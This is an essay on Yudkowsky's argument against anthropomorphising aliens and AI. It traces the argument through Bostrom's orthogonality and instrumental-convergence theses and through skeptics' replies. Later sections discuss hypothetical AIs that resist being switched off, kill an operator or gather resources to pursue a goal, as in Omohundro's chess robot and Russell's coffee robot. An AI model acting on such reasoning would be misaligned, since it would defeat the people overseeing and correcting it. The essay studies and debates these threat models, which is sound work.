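Yudkowsky predicts that the next angry alien you see on television will show its anger with a human facial expression. He says that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same expressions. Psychologists dispute how universal these expressions are, but his prediction is likely to hold either way because human actors usually play the aliens.

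### Why humans are alike, and why that misleads them

Yudkowsky argues from evolution that humans have much the same mental machinery. A complex organ such as an eye depends on many genes that must work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation. If people had different complex machinery, he says, the parts wouldn't fit together in their children.

A simplified calculation, which isn't his, shows why. Suppose an organ works only in people who carry all ten of a set of gene variants, and half the population carries each variant. If the variants mix at random, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. If 99 per cent of people carry each variant, about 90 per cent have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build and keep a complex organ only if nearly everyone ends up with nearly all the variants it needs.

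The argument allows for differences of degree and differences that depend on one gene or a few. It also allows for the two sexes, because each sex carries most of the genes for both kinds of body and a genetic switch selects between them. One commenter under the essay thought autism was an exception. Another, who described himself as mildly autistic, replied that autistic people have no complex machinery that others lack entirely, and that they can have children with people who aren't autistic. The reply fits Yudkowsky's argument, but it doesn't show how much the permitted variations can change someone's experience.

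Yudkowsky's reason for thinking humans are alike doesn't apply to aliens, because they don't have children with humans and so nothing keeps their machinery the same as ours. Members of an alien species might not even be like each other. He asks whether they reproduce sexually, swap small pieces of genetic material as bacteria do, or form colonies as fungi do. In a species that reproduced by cloning, separate lineages could develop quite different minds.

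For our ancestors, other people were the only minds worth modelling in detail, and these minds worked more or less like their own. Yudkowsky argues that humans therefore evolved a shortcut for predicting each other. Nobody can calculate what another brain will do neuron by neuron, so you set up your own brain to imitate it. You can predict what an angry man will do, without being angry yourself, by working out what you would do if you had his beliefs and his anger. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference.

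The shortcut stops working when the other mind has emotions you have never felt, or lacks ones you have. Yudkowsky imagines an alien that watches the Marx Brothers and has no idea what is going on, because it has never had anything like a sense of humour. He tells his readers not to pity it, because they have never "antled". When one reader asked what this meant, another replied that it must be something aliens do that humans can't imagine. Yudkowsky compares insisting that the alien would laugh if the jokes were funnier to speaking English loudly and slowly to foreigners.

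Empathic inference fails among humans too. A commenter called Anne, who is on the autistic spectrum, wrote on Overcoming Bias that people had misread her throughout her childhood. They interpreted her behaviour as if it were their own, so they thought she didn't care when she cared deeply, and that she was nervous because she fidgeted. Her case supports Yudkowsky's argument, because a fairly small difference was enough to mislead people who can usually judge others by themselves.

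Yudkowsky goes too far when he says that imitation is the only reason we can understand other brains. The mildly autistic commenter said he had learned to guess what people were thinking with the same abilities he used to understand car engines. Hunters learn what deer will do, although Yudkowsky sets aside animals that people only had to tame or trap. People can also predict what a mind will do from what it wants and what getting it would take, as Stanisław Lem did with alien invaders.

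### A designer without emotions

Yudkowsky expects many readers to say that any mind able to build complex machines must have something like emotions. He answers by pointing to natural selection, which feels nothing but has produced eyes and wings, which are more complex than most machines people make. He calls it a "Real Alien", an optimisation process that doesn't work like us.

Yudkowsky says that much of the progress in biology since the 1960s came from forbidding biologists to treat natural selection as a person. Some had thought, for example, that animals limit their breeding to spare their group a food shortage, as considerate people might. But an animal that breeds more will usually leave more descendants, so selection tends not to favor such restraint. Yudkowsky doubts that biologists would have stopped treating selection as a person without clear mathematics and overwhelming experimental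 evidence.

Natural selection is a counterexample to the claim that complex design requires emotion, but Yudkowsky's imagined opponents made a claim about minds, and natural selection isn't a mind. It can't plan, and it takes enormous numbers of generations to produce complex designs. A mind has to decide quickly, and a commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested that emotions are shortcuts for doing this, since fear makes you run from danger before you have thought about it. An alien with a limited brain might need shortcuts too, but they would suit the problems its own ancestors faced, so even this argument gives no reason to expect aliens to have human emotions.

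### Is the warning any use?

A commenter who wrote as an economist called the essay's message "very weak advice", because telling people that they might be biased only makes them less certain about everything. It is more useful to tell them to distrust their judgement when drunk, because they can then trust it more when sober. A warning against assuming that aliens are like us should therefore say where the assumption is most likely to be wrong.

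A numerical example illustrates the complaint. Suppose someone makes a hundred predictions about aliens, each with 90 per cent confidence. Fifty are about physics, of which 90 per cent come true, and fifty are about feelings, of which only 10 per cent come true, so half come true overall. A general warning would at best lower the confidence in every prediction to 50 per cent, which is correct on average but nearly useless. A specific warning would leave the predictions about physics unchanged and reverse those about feelings.

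Yudkowsky's essays imply a more specific warning against two kinds of prediction: those that someone reached by imagining being the alien, and those that depend on a word such as "attractive" or "funny" without specifying to whom. A prediction that a starship needs a great deal of energy is neither kind. This warning answers much of the complaint, but it leaves open what readers should predict the monster wants once they stop assuming it is lustful.

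### Real aliens and convenient ones

According to Yudkowsky, science fiction readers consider writing real aliens the true test of an author. He recommends Jack Vance, whose humans from other cultures he finds more alien than most aliens, and *The Mote in God's Eye* by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. His example of failure is a *Star Trek* episode in which aliens independently produced the preamble to the United States Constitution, word for word. OrphanWilde, commenting under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits* (2012), replied that the episode fails only if it was meant to show how contact with aliens would go, and that it was a story about people, as Gene Roddenberry had intended the series to be.

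Yudkowsky also rejects "conveniently incomprehensible" aliens, which do whatever the plot needs for mysterious reasons of their own. This need not rule out Lem's strategy of preserving the mystery, because Lem had much the same worry, as his complaint about the fairy-tale ending of *Roadside Picnic* shows.

Lem and Yudkowsky differ about whether the reader should ever understand the alien. Lem wanted a puzzle the reader can't solve, while Yudkowsky seems to want an alien that makes sense on its own terms. A commenter called mtraven told Yudkowsky that he was asking for something non-human but still close enough to talk to. A really different intelligence might not look like one, mtraven said, and termite mounds might be intelligent in a way we can't appreciate. Another commenter, J. Thomas, argued that aliens who make no sense are all basically the same alien. In a comment on MinibearRex's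 post, stcredzero worried that stressing how alien aliens are, which is supposed to prevent complacency, creates "another kind of 'woo'".

J. Thomas identifies the main weakness of mystery as a strategy. If an alien could do anything, nothing it does can surprise anyone, and the author has told us no more about it than Fred did about Bloogah. Lem's best aliens avoid this because they behave in such specific ways. A reader could notice if the ocean on *Solaris* began to behave like a person. But without an explanation of that behaviour, somebody who had to deal with such an alien still couldn't predict what it would do next, as they would need to.

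The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a more modest aim. He wrote that writers will never succeed in creating real aliens, so they might do better with "hypothetical humans", who differ from us in one or two important ways. His example was the middle part of Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, about the family life of aliens with three sexes. If Yudkowsky is right about empathic inference, a writer imagining an alien can do little more than change one trait and let her own brain supply the rest.

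Changing even one human trait in an alien is harder than it looks, though removing a trait is easier than adding one. The Vulcans of *Star Trek* are supposed to have logic where humans have emotion. A commenter under *Humans in Funny Suits* said the writers had only created a character who behaves like a human and "then complains that it's not logical". Another pointed out that Vulcans have emotions but repress them, as many humans do.

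What looks like an alien drive may also be an ordinary response to unusual circumstances. J. Thomas gives the example of Niven's puppeteers, herd animals whose technology lets them live forever. They avoid every risk and regard any puppeteer willing to board a spacecraft as insane. The immortal humans in Niven's story "Safe at Any Speed" behave the same way. J. Thomas took this as a limit of Niven's imagination. It could equally mean that almost any creature that wanted to go on living, and could do so forever, would avoid spaceships.

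## From aliens to AI: the argument in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's risk writing

Yudkowsky had used the pulp monster in an argument about AI before he blogged about it in 2008. Near the end of *Humans in Funny Suits*, he complains that it is hard to stop people from imagining themselves in an alien's place. He says he has been "fighting that battle on AI for years", and he had been doing so since at least 2001.

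### A machine that doesn't hit back

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) discusses how to design an AI that would help people and not harm them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the work on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky calls anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". He argues, as in his later essays, that our instincts about other minds are accurate only for human minds, and that we get no warning when we apply them to anything else.

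Yudkowsky gives the example of a punch in the nose. A human will usually punch back, and will clench his fists before deciding anything. An AI would have no such reflex unless somebody gave it one. In his account, an AI with no social instincts might first notice that a fist had hit its nose, and plan to stand somewhere else next time. Once it understood that humans do things on purpose, it would realise that the fist would follow it. It might then try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive behind it, perhaps by politely asking the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would be a strange idea to it, because hurting a human would not in itself benefit the AI.

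Retaliation helps only indirectly, by deterring people from hitting someone who might hit back. Humans don't need to know this, because evolution gave them the reflex to retaliate. An AI would have to work out that it and its attacker were opponents, as in chess, and that attackers think about the consequences. Even then, Yudkowsky expects that hitting back would do the AI more harm than good, because onlookers would want to destroy a machine that had punched a human.

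Yudkowsky admits that a real AI wouldn't have to invent the idea of retaliation, because it would have read thousands of hints on the internet that humans punch back. Reading about this reflex wouldn't give the AI the same reflex, but his concession became more important once engineers began training AI systems on human writing.

### The monster in the 2006 chapter

Yudkowsky (2006) used the monster in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The draft and a Korean translation are both dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, but Yudkowsky's page for the chapter gives a copyright date of 2007. The draft is about eighteen months older than the first of the blog essays, which appeared in March 2008.

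The blog essay tells the story of the artist in much the same way as the chapter, so Yudkowsky seems to have made the argument about AI first and turned it into a more general lesson later. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he tells readers not to think that the failure to imagine aliens is "just about SF, or even just about AI", which fits this order.

Besides the monster, the chapter uses the example of Agent Smith, the artificial intelligence in *The Matrix*, who seems cool and unemotional until he talks about his disgust with humanity, when his face shows disgust as a human's would. Yudkowsky also describes an experiment that Barrett and Keil published in 1996. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once and attend to several things at a time. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they described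 a God who was in one place and did one thing after another. Other subjects read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake significantly less often.

This is better evidence of unconscious anthropomorphism than the magazine covers, because the subjects contradicted beliefs they had stated themselves. But the experiment was about abilities, such as being in two places at once, and didn't test what people thought God or Uncomp wanted. People may also put events in order simply because stories usually do. The result makes it more plausible that people attribute human motives to machines without noticing, but it doesn't show this directly.

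In the chapter, the illustrator defends his cover by pointing to women's soft skin, much as Fred does in the later essay. He adds that an advanced species of bug would genetically engineer itself to like soft skin. Yudkowsky calls this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The bugs might be able to change their tastes, but a bug that likes hard shells has no reason to do so. Someone could make the same mistake about AI by saying that a clever machine would see that compassion is better than indifference and rewrite itself to be compassionate. An indifferent machine would first need a reason to prefer compassion.

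Yudkowsky adds that the illustrator started with a picture in his head and looked for reasons afterwards, and that no rationalisation can change where the belief came from. That is true, but a belief with a bad origin can still be correct. The argument about soft skin fails because of the gap Yudkowsky had already pointed out.

### Bostrom's version

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes the passage about the monster from Yudkowsky's chapter. Bostrom had probably known the passage for years, since he edited the book and Yudkowsky thanks him for comments. Bostrom begins with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, but their brains would look nearly identical even under a microscope. He thinks all human minds form a small cluster among possible minds.

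He then claims that an AI could be much less like us than an alien could. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury, disease or offspring. A social alien might also be loyal to its group and resent free riders. An artificial mind needn't care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

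In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) repeated the comparison for a much wider audience and reprinted some pulp covers with it. In the caption, he ranks three explanations for the covers: the least likely is that aliens prefer blondes, a more likely one is that the illustrators committed the mind projection fallacy, and the most likely is that the publisher wanted to attract the magazine's target readers. *Slate* ran an adapted extract that included the alien. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) reproduces part of that extract, in which the alien has become green and scaly.

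The caption is a joke, but the history of the covers suggests that the ranking is right. That history also weakens the passage Bostrom had quoted two years earlier, according to which the artist believed that the alien would feel desire. This doesn't affect the argument about AI, because none of its premises is about artists.

### The argument in four steps

Neither writer sets the argument out as a list, but it can be reconstructed as three premises and a conclusion:

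1. Human drives come from a particular evolutionary history.
2. An AI doesn't have that history.
3. Intelligence alone doesn't supply the drives.
4. So nobody should assume that an AI has them without some further reason.

The claim about evolution is well supported for drives such as lust, anger and the fear of death. Culture has a large effect on what people fear or find attractive, but they must already be able to feel fear and attraction. The word "particular" is harder to defend, because a drive that solves a common problem could evolve more than once. Bostrom accepts this when he allows that aliens could feel loyalty and resentment. A machine might therefore acquire similar drives if it faced the same problems and some process rewarded the same solutions.

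An AI has no ancestors who ran from predators, but it could get human drives in other ways. Bostrom notes that a faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although he warns that the copying could corrupt them. The same exception applies to Lem's reasoning about thinking machines.

Selection could also act on the machines themselves, as it does on the programs in Lem's *Golem XIV*. Yudkowsky worries that researchers might produce AI by accumulating successful algorithms without understanding how they work together, and he compares this to natural selection. Such a process would keep whatever its makers rewarded, which might well include persistence but probably not lust.

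A commenter under *Humans in Funny Suits* asked how alien an intelligence would be if it "grew up" in our culture and had to function well among people. In 2008 the question was about hypothetical machines, but today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Bostrom calls his version of the third premise the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, so that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

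Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use this skill to count the sand on Boracay efficiently, but not to decide whether the sand was worth counting. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. That view would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but he thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Some moral beliefs may motivate the people who hold them, but a very intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or might have a stronger desire that overrode them.

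Some philosophers would object that certain goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Bostrom says the man could still be very intelligent, and leaves open whether his preference is irrational.

Bostrom's definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative. If people recognise moral truths through some ability other than planning, a machine could lack that ability and still count as intelligent. He hasn't shown that engineers could build a highly capable machine without it. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations are logically possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice. The thesis is therefore a good answer to the claim that a superintelligent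 machine *must* be kind, or must be ambitious, but it doesn't tell us how many intelligent machines will be either.

### "Need not" and "will not"

In 2012 Bostrom mostly kept to the weaker claim that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically" about the things evolved creatures care about, which leaves open that it might. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, which the blog post *General artificial intelligences will be aliens* reproduces, he goes further and says that most AIs will likely be extremely alien. His reason is that love, hate and pride are complex adaptations, which engineers could recreate only with deliberate and expensive effort.

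Yudkowsky's chapter makes a similar argument by asking readers to imagine a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny circle, which lies inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map contains no minds we know. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky concludes that the range of possible minds is too large for anthropomorphism to be a legitimate way of reasoning.

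But we can't infer how likely a humanlike AI is from the number of possible designs, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Suppose that only one possible design in a million has humanlike drives. An engineer who chose at random would almost never get one. If a fifth of all engineers tried to copy human motives, however, and a quarter of those succeeded, one AI in twenty would have them, no matter how many other designs were possible.

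Yudkowsky knows that engineers choose what to build. He points out that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they stick to designs they understand. He is criticizing people who think they can predict what an AI will do when all they know about it is that it is intelligent. He is right about them, and his argument doesn't depend on the map.

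Bostrom's point about complexity is a better reason to expect alien minds. If a human emotion has ten necessary parts, and each independently has an even chance of turning up in an AI, only one AI in 1,024 will have the emotion. Real emotions probably have many more than ten parts. The same reasoning applies to an organ that needs ten gene variants, an example in Yudkowsky's chapter.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the ten parts arise independently. If a single cause supplied them all together, their small probabilities couldn't simply be multiplied, and AIs might quite often have the whole emotion. Copying a brain would be such a cause, and training a machine to imitate people might be another. Training by imitation wouldn't require anyone to understand the emotion or recreate it piece by piece.

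Bostrom also says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi or counting the sand on Boracay, than one with humanlike values. This is plausible for pi, because a short program can calculate its digits. Counting sand is harder, since the machine would have to tell sand from crushed shell and decide where the beach ends, but defining that task is still much simpler than describing everything that humans value. The comparison matters only if engineers write down an AI's goals, though, and they might train it instead.

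The argument therefore strongly supports the claim that an AI need not be humanlike. Whether an AI will be humanlike depends on how people build it, which no fact about aliens or evolution can settle.

### Neither malice nor kindness

The argument against assuming that an AI will hate us also applies to assuming that it will love us. *Creating Friendly AI* notes that people have told stories about AIs as enemies, allies and comrades. In these stories, the enemies revolt, the allies may betray us, and the comrades' affection may not last. Yudkowsky traces all these stories, friendly and hostile, to human social instincts.

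In a footnote, he describes an AI that controls a city's traffic and regards congestion as bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds, because it would never have occurred to it that running people over is bad, not because it valued traffic above human life. Lem's example of a steel mill that ruins an economy by doing its job well is much the same.

By 2006 Yudkowsky was more worried about people who expected AI to be kind. He thought that researchers who knew they didn't know how to build a friendly AI would be fairly safe, and that the danger came from those who believed their AI would be friendly without any detailed idea of what that meant. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, for example, had proposed building machines that would learn to recognise happy human faces and voices and try to produce more of them. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful enough machine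 of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

Other reassuring stories have the same problem. An article in Quillette (2024) raises the possibility that a curious superintelligence might keep an inhabited Earth as an "organism lab" while it mined the rest of the solar system. People who find this comforting are relying on the machine's curiosity. A machine might want knowledge as a means to something else, but then it would keep us only as long as we were useful.

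Yudkowsky says in *Humans in Funny Suits* that laughter can be beautiful and valuable even if most possible minds don't have it. The same could be said of kindness, and a designer who valued it would have to put it into the machine on purpose.

The argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous, either. A machine without any human drives might do nothing at all, or harmlessly calculate pi. The traffic controller kills people only because pedestrians get in the way of its goal, it can direct cars, and none of its goals gives it a reason not to kill. To show that an AI without human drives would be dangerous, the argument needs a further claim about what the AI would want. Bostrom makes one in the same paper, where he argues that survival and certain other instrumental goals would help an AI achieve almost any final goal.

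In 2001 Yudkowsky found AI's lack of human drives partly reassuring. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section headed "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", and it stresses that some of the differences between AIs and people would depend on the designers. Designers wouldn't have to remove spite or wounded pride from an AI that never had them. The premises are compatible with both optimism and pessimism, and Yudkowsky already thought in 2001 that failure could deprive humanity of its future, so he didn't simply change from an optimist into a pessimist.

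People who stop expecting an AI to have human drives can also make the opposite mistake. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against treating an AI as a "mere machine". This way of thinking once led people to declare that computers could never draw pictures that humans would find beautiful. Concluding that an AI without lust or anger can't have goals would be a similar mistake.

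### What the alien adds

Nobody has observed an alien, so aliens can't be evidence about what minds are like. When Bostrom says that an AI could be less like us than an alien, everything he knows about the alien comes from the theory of evolution. He could leave out the alien and say that evolution explains our drives and that an AI needn't have evolved.

The philosopher Susan Schneider reasons in the opposite direction, from AI to aliens. Her book chapter *Alien Minds* argues that any alien civilisations we encounter will probably be forms of superintelligent AI, and draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to discuss how they might think. If she is right, Bostrom's contrast between evolved aliens and artificial minds won't apply to the aliens we are most likely to meet. Using her aliens to support his claims about AI would also be circular, because she relies partly on his book to describe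 them.

The alien analogy is useful but can mislead. It gives readers a familiar picture of a mind that isn't human, and most can easily see that an alien monster has no reason to want a human woman. But an alien's motives would already be fixed when it arrived, without human involvement, whereas humans build AI and can influence what it wants, on purpose or by accident. The analogy leaves out this influence, which largely determines whether an AI will turn out humanlike.

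The monster on the cover is most useful to the argument as an example of a human error, treating a human reaction as a fact about the world. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that almost everyone agrees in the abstract that AIs will be alien, but that "Encountering specific alienness is always a shock." Readers who laugh at the cover have noticed someone else making the error, and may be quicker to notice when they make it about a machine. The example would teach this even if no artist had ever made the mistake.

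Recognizing that anthropomorphism is an error isn't enough to predict what an AI will want. A person with a bad reason for expecting a machine to be angry may still be right, if its makers happened to build an angry machine.

### Whether the argument came from Lem

The link from Yudkowsky to Bostrom is well documented, since Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's chapter and names him as its author. No similar documentation links the argument to Stanisław Lem. *Humans in Funny Suits* credits science fiction fandom with the idea that writers should create real aliens, and it recommends Jack Vance and the novel by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. It doesn't mention Lem, although a reader recommended his *Solaris* and *Eden* in the comments. The chapter's discussion of anthropomorphism cites biologists, psychologists and E. T. Jaynes, but not Lem, and Bostrom doesn't cite Lem where he introduces the alien.

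Missing citations are weak evidence against influence, because people forget where they found an idea or pick it up second-hand. Yudkowsky could have read Lem's essays on science fiction and *Golem XIV*, which were both available in English from 1984. *Summa Technologiae*, where Lem calls the revolt of the machines a myth, is a less likely source for Yudkowsky's chapter or Bostrom's paper, because both came out before its first complete English translation in 2013.

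The arguments also differ. Lem complained mainly that alien invaders had nothing to gain and that their cultures were all alike, and he hardly mentioned lust. Yudkowsky starts with lust and doesn't mention the cost of an invasion in the passage, though one would expect him to if he had taken the argument from Lem's essays.

Lem and Yudkowsky agree about where human drives come from, but both could have learned that from biologists. Yudkowsky cites George Williams, who held the gene-centred view of evolution before Lem had his character Golem express it. Anyone who accepts that view and thinks about machines could soon conclude that a machine needn't want what people want. Lem and Yudkowsky most likely reached similar conclusions separately. Lem could still have influenced Yudkowsky indirectly, since his novels were well known among the science fiction readers whom Yudkowsky credits.

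## Sceptics who turn the charge of anthropomorphism against AI risk

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that nobody should assume an AI has human drives, because it lacks the history that gave them to us. Several prominent sceptics agree, but conclude that people who fear AI make this mistake themselves when they imagine a machine that wants to rule the world.

### The alpha male and the elephant

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, an essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) writes that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate.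 He finds it telling that many prophets of AI don't consider that it might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anybody.

Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His remark about AI developing along female lines is fair, since people who imagine an AI as a person tend to imagine a particular kind of man. But an AI with the temperament of a peaceable woman would be just as humanlike, so it is no better as a prediction.

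Pinker also argues that engineers will build in safeguards, as they do with table saws and food processors, and that AI is progressing slowly enough for them to correct mistakes. He asks rhetorically why an AI would want to disable those safeguards, but his critics have an answer.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, September 2019). They wrote that people associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates who used their intelligence to gain rank. AI never went through natural selection, they argued, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people give it.

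LeCun and Zador draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

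Animals such as orangutans are good evidence that intelligence doesn't have to come with a desire to dominate. But that desire isn't the only reason to harm others. People have cleared orangutans' forests for timber and palm oil.

### A portrait of the companies

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the accusation more specific in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), which starts with the entrepreneur Elon Musk's example of an AI given the task of picking strawberries. As it redesigns itself to be more effective, it might decide to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang points out that a superintelligence could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician whose theorems nobody understands. He thinks technologists imagine the strawberry picker, "a devil in their own image", because it behaves like their own companies,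 which try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors.

Lem had accused science fiction writers of projecting their fears in much the same way. Like Lem, Chiang offers little evidence about what goes on in anybody's unconscious. The idea isn't peculiar to Silicon Valley either, since Lem himself imagined a steel mill that ruins its rivals, and he was writing in communist Poland in 1964. (His mill was competing in a market, though, so Chiang might count it on his side.)

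The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied with an analogy in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Dismissing the feared AI because it resembles companies is like noticing that a fusion power plant resembles a star, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build one. The resemblance may even support the warning about AI, because Chiang describes organisations that do damage without malice while pursuing a narrow goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who takes the risk seriously, uses fossil-fuel companies as an example for this reason.

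Chiang also finds it odd that these imaginary AIs can solve problems no human can, yet never step back and ask whether their plan is a good idea, as most adults have done. He calls this ability insight. But "good", like "sexy", depends on who is judging. A strawberry picker could examine its plan with great care and find it excellent, because no other plan would produce as many strawberries. Chiang says the AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries isn't in its own best interests. This assumes that its interests are rather like ours, so he is anthropomorphising the AI, as he accuses the technologists of doing.

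He considers whether technology companies spread the fear on purpose to distract people from the companies' behaviour, but rejects this because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had the most to gain from a distraction, was complacent about AI. After a new round of warnings in September 2026, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argued that the industry had cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can comprehend, and had come to believe it. That may explain why the warnings get so much attention, but whether they are true depends on what an AI would do.

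### Chess, coffee and the off switch

The main reply to the sceptics is that an AI could have reasons to survive and gather resources without any instinct to do either. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

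*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it acquires the instrumental goal of staying plugged in. If it expects its operator to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and its goal gives no weight to his life. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

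Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI with a goal that lies some way in the future would usually have a reason to survive until then. Bostrom thinks it would have an even more basic reason to keep its final goals from changing. A program that can copy itself needn't preserve any particular copy, as long as something keeps pursuing the same goals.

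Bostrom dislikes calling these goals drives, because the word suggests an urge that a person feels and may resist by willpower. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do it. This is a good answer to Pinker and LeCun, who deny that an AI would have the urge. The reply doesn't need it to have one. (Omohundro rather spoils the effect by comparing his chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath", which invites readers to imagine a person again.)

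Russell gave a simpler example in 2019, when LeCun posted on Facebook the article he had written with Zador. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. The robot doesn't need hatred, love of power or a survival instinct to press it, because it can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off.

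The example depends on simple arithmetic, which is not Russell's. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot can expect 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button even when *p* is one in a million.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. LeCun objected that designers would have to be ridiculously stupid to build such a powerful machine without safeguards. Let *r* be the chance that retaliation stops the coffee from arriving, and let *h* be a penalty that the designers attach to harming someone. Pressing the button is now worth 1 − *r* − *h*, so the robot presses it only if

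*p* > *r* + *h*

A penalty of 1 or more rules this out completely, since *p* can't be greater than 1.

Russell is right that the danger follows from the goal he described, and LeCun is right that a different goal would remove it. They disagree about whether designers would think of every penalty a much more capable machine would need. For example, a robot penalised for disabling people might lock them out of the room instead. Russell's real-world example was Facebook, which had chosen what to show people by how much they clicked and had to stop because this was the wrong objective. LeCun found this history reassuring because the company had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective.

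LeCun's answer works as long as people can still change the objective. Facebook's software had no plans of its own and couldn't resist such a change. If Bostrom is right, a machine that understood that its designers were about to change its objective would have a reason to stop them. Correcting mistakes as they appear would then be least reliable for the machines that worry him.

In the same exchange, LeCun argued that a robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can then turn it off. This is true of any goal that the robot can finish, but Omohundro's chess robot always has another game to win. LeCun also thought that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans, which aren't social, would try to dominate each other. But a solitary orangutan gains little by ruling others, so it probably wouldn't try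 even if instrumental goals were strong.

### Does an intelligent machine have to want anything?

The chess robot and the coffee robot each have a fixed goal and pursue it without distraction. Sceptics can answer that this is itself a picture of a human, or of an unusually obsessive one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why an intelligent machine should have desires at all, when it might play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. Gallow then sets this doubt aside and argues that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow even for a machine that has desires.

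Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine might benefit from more resources and still have no good reason to pursue them. If its only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

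Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at very little cost. He replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about its desires. He warns against projecting human desires onto an alien intelligence, the same warning Bostrom began with.

He then supposes that the machine's desires are a random selection from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices this would make more likely. He finds that the machine would generally tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general tendency to survive, improve itself or acquire resources. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

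This is a problem for the claim that self-preservation follows from rationality alone, but less of a problem for predictions about machines that people will actually build. Desires selected at random can include a desire to destroy oneself, but few customers would pay for a machine with that desire. A machine has to keep working to achieve most useful goals, and it has no options left once someone switches it off. Gallow accepts that keeping options open may overlap with survival or gaining resources in particular decisions, so much depends on which decisions a real machine would face.

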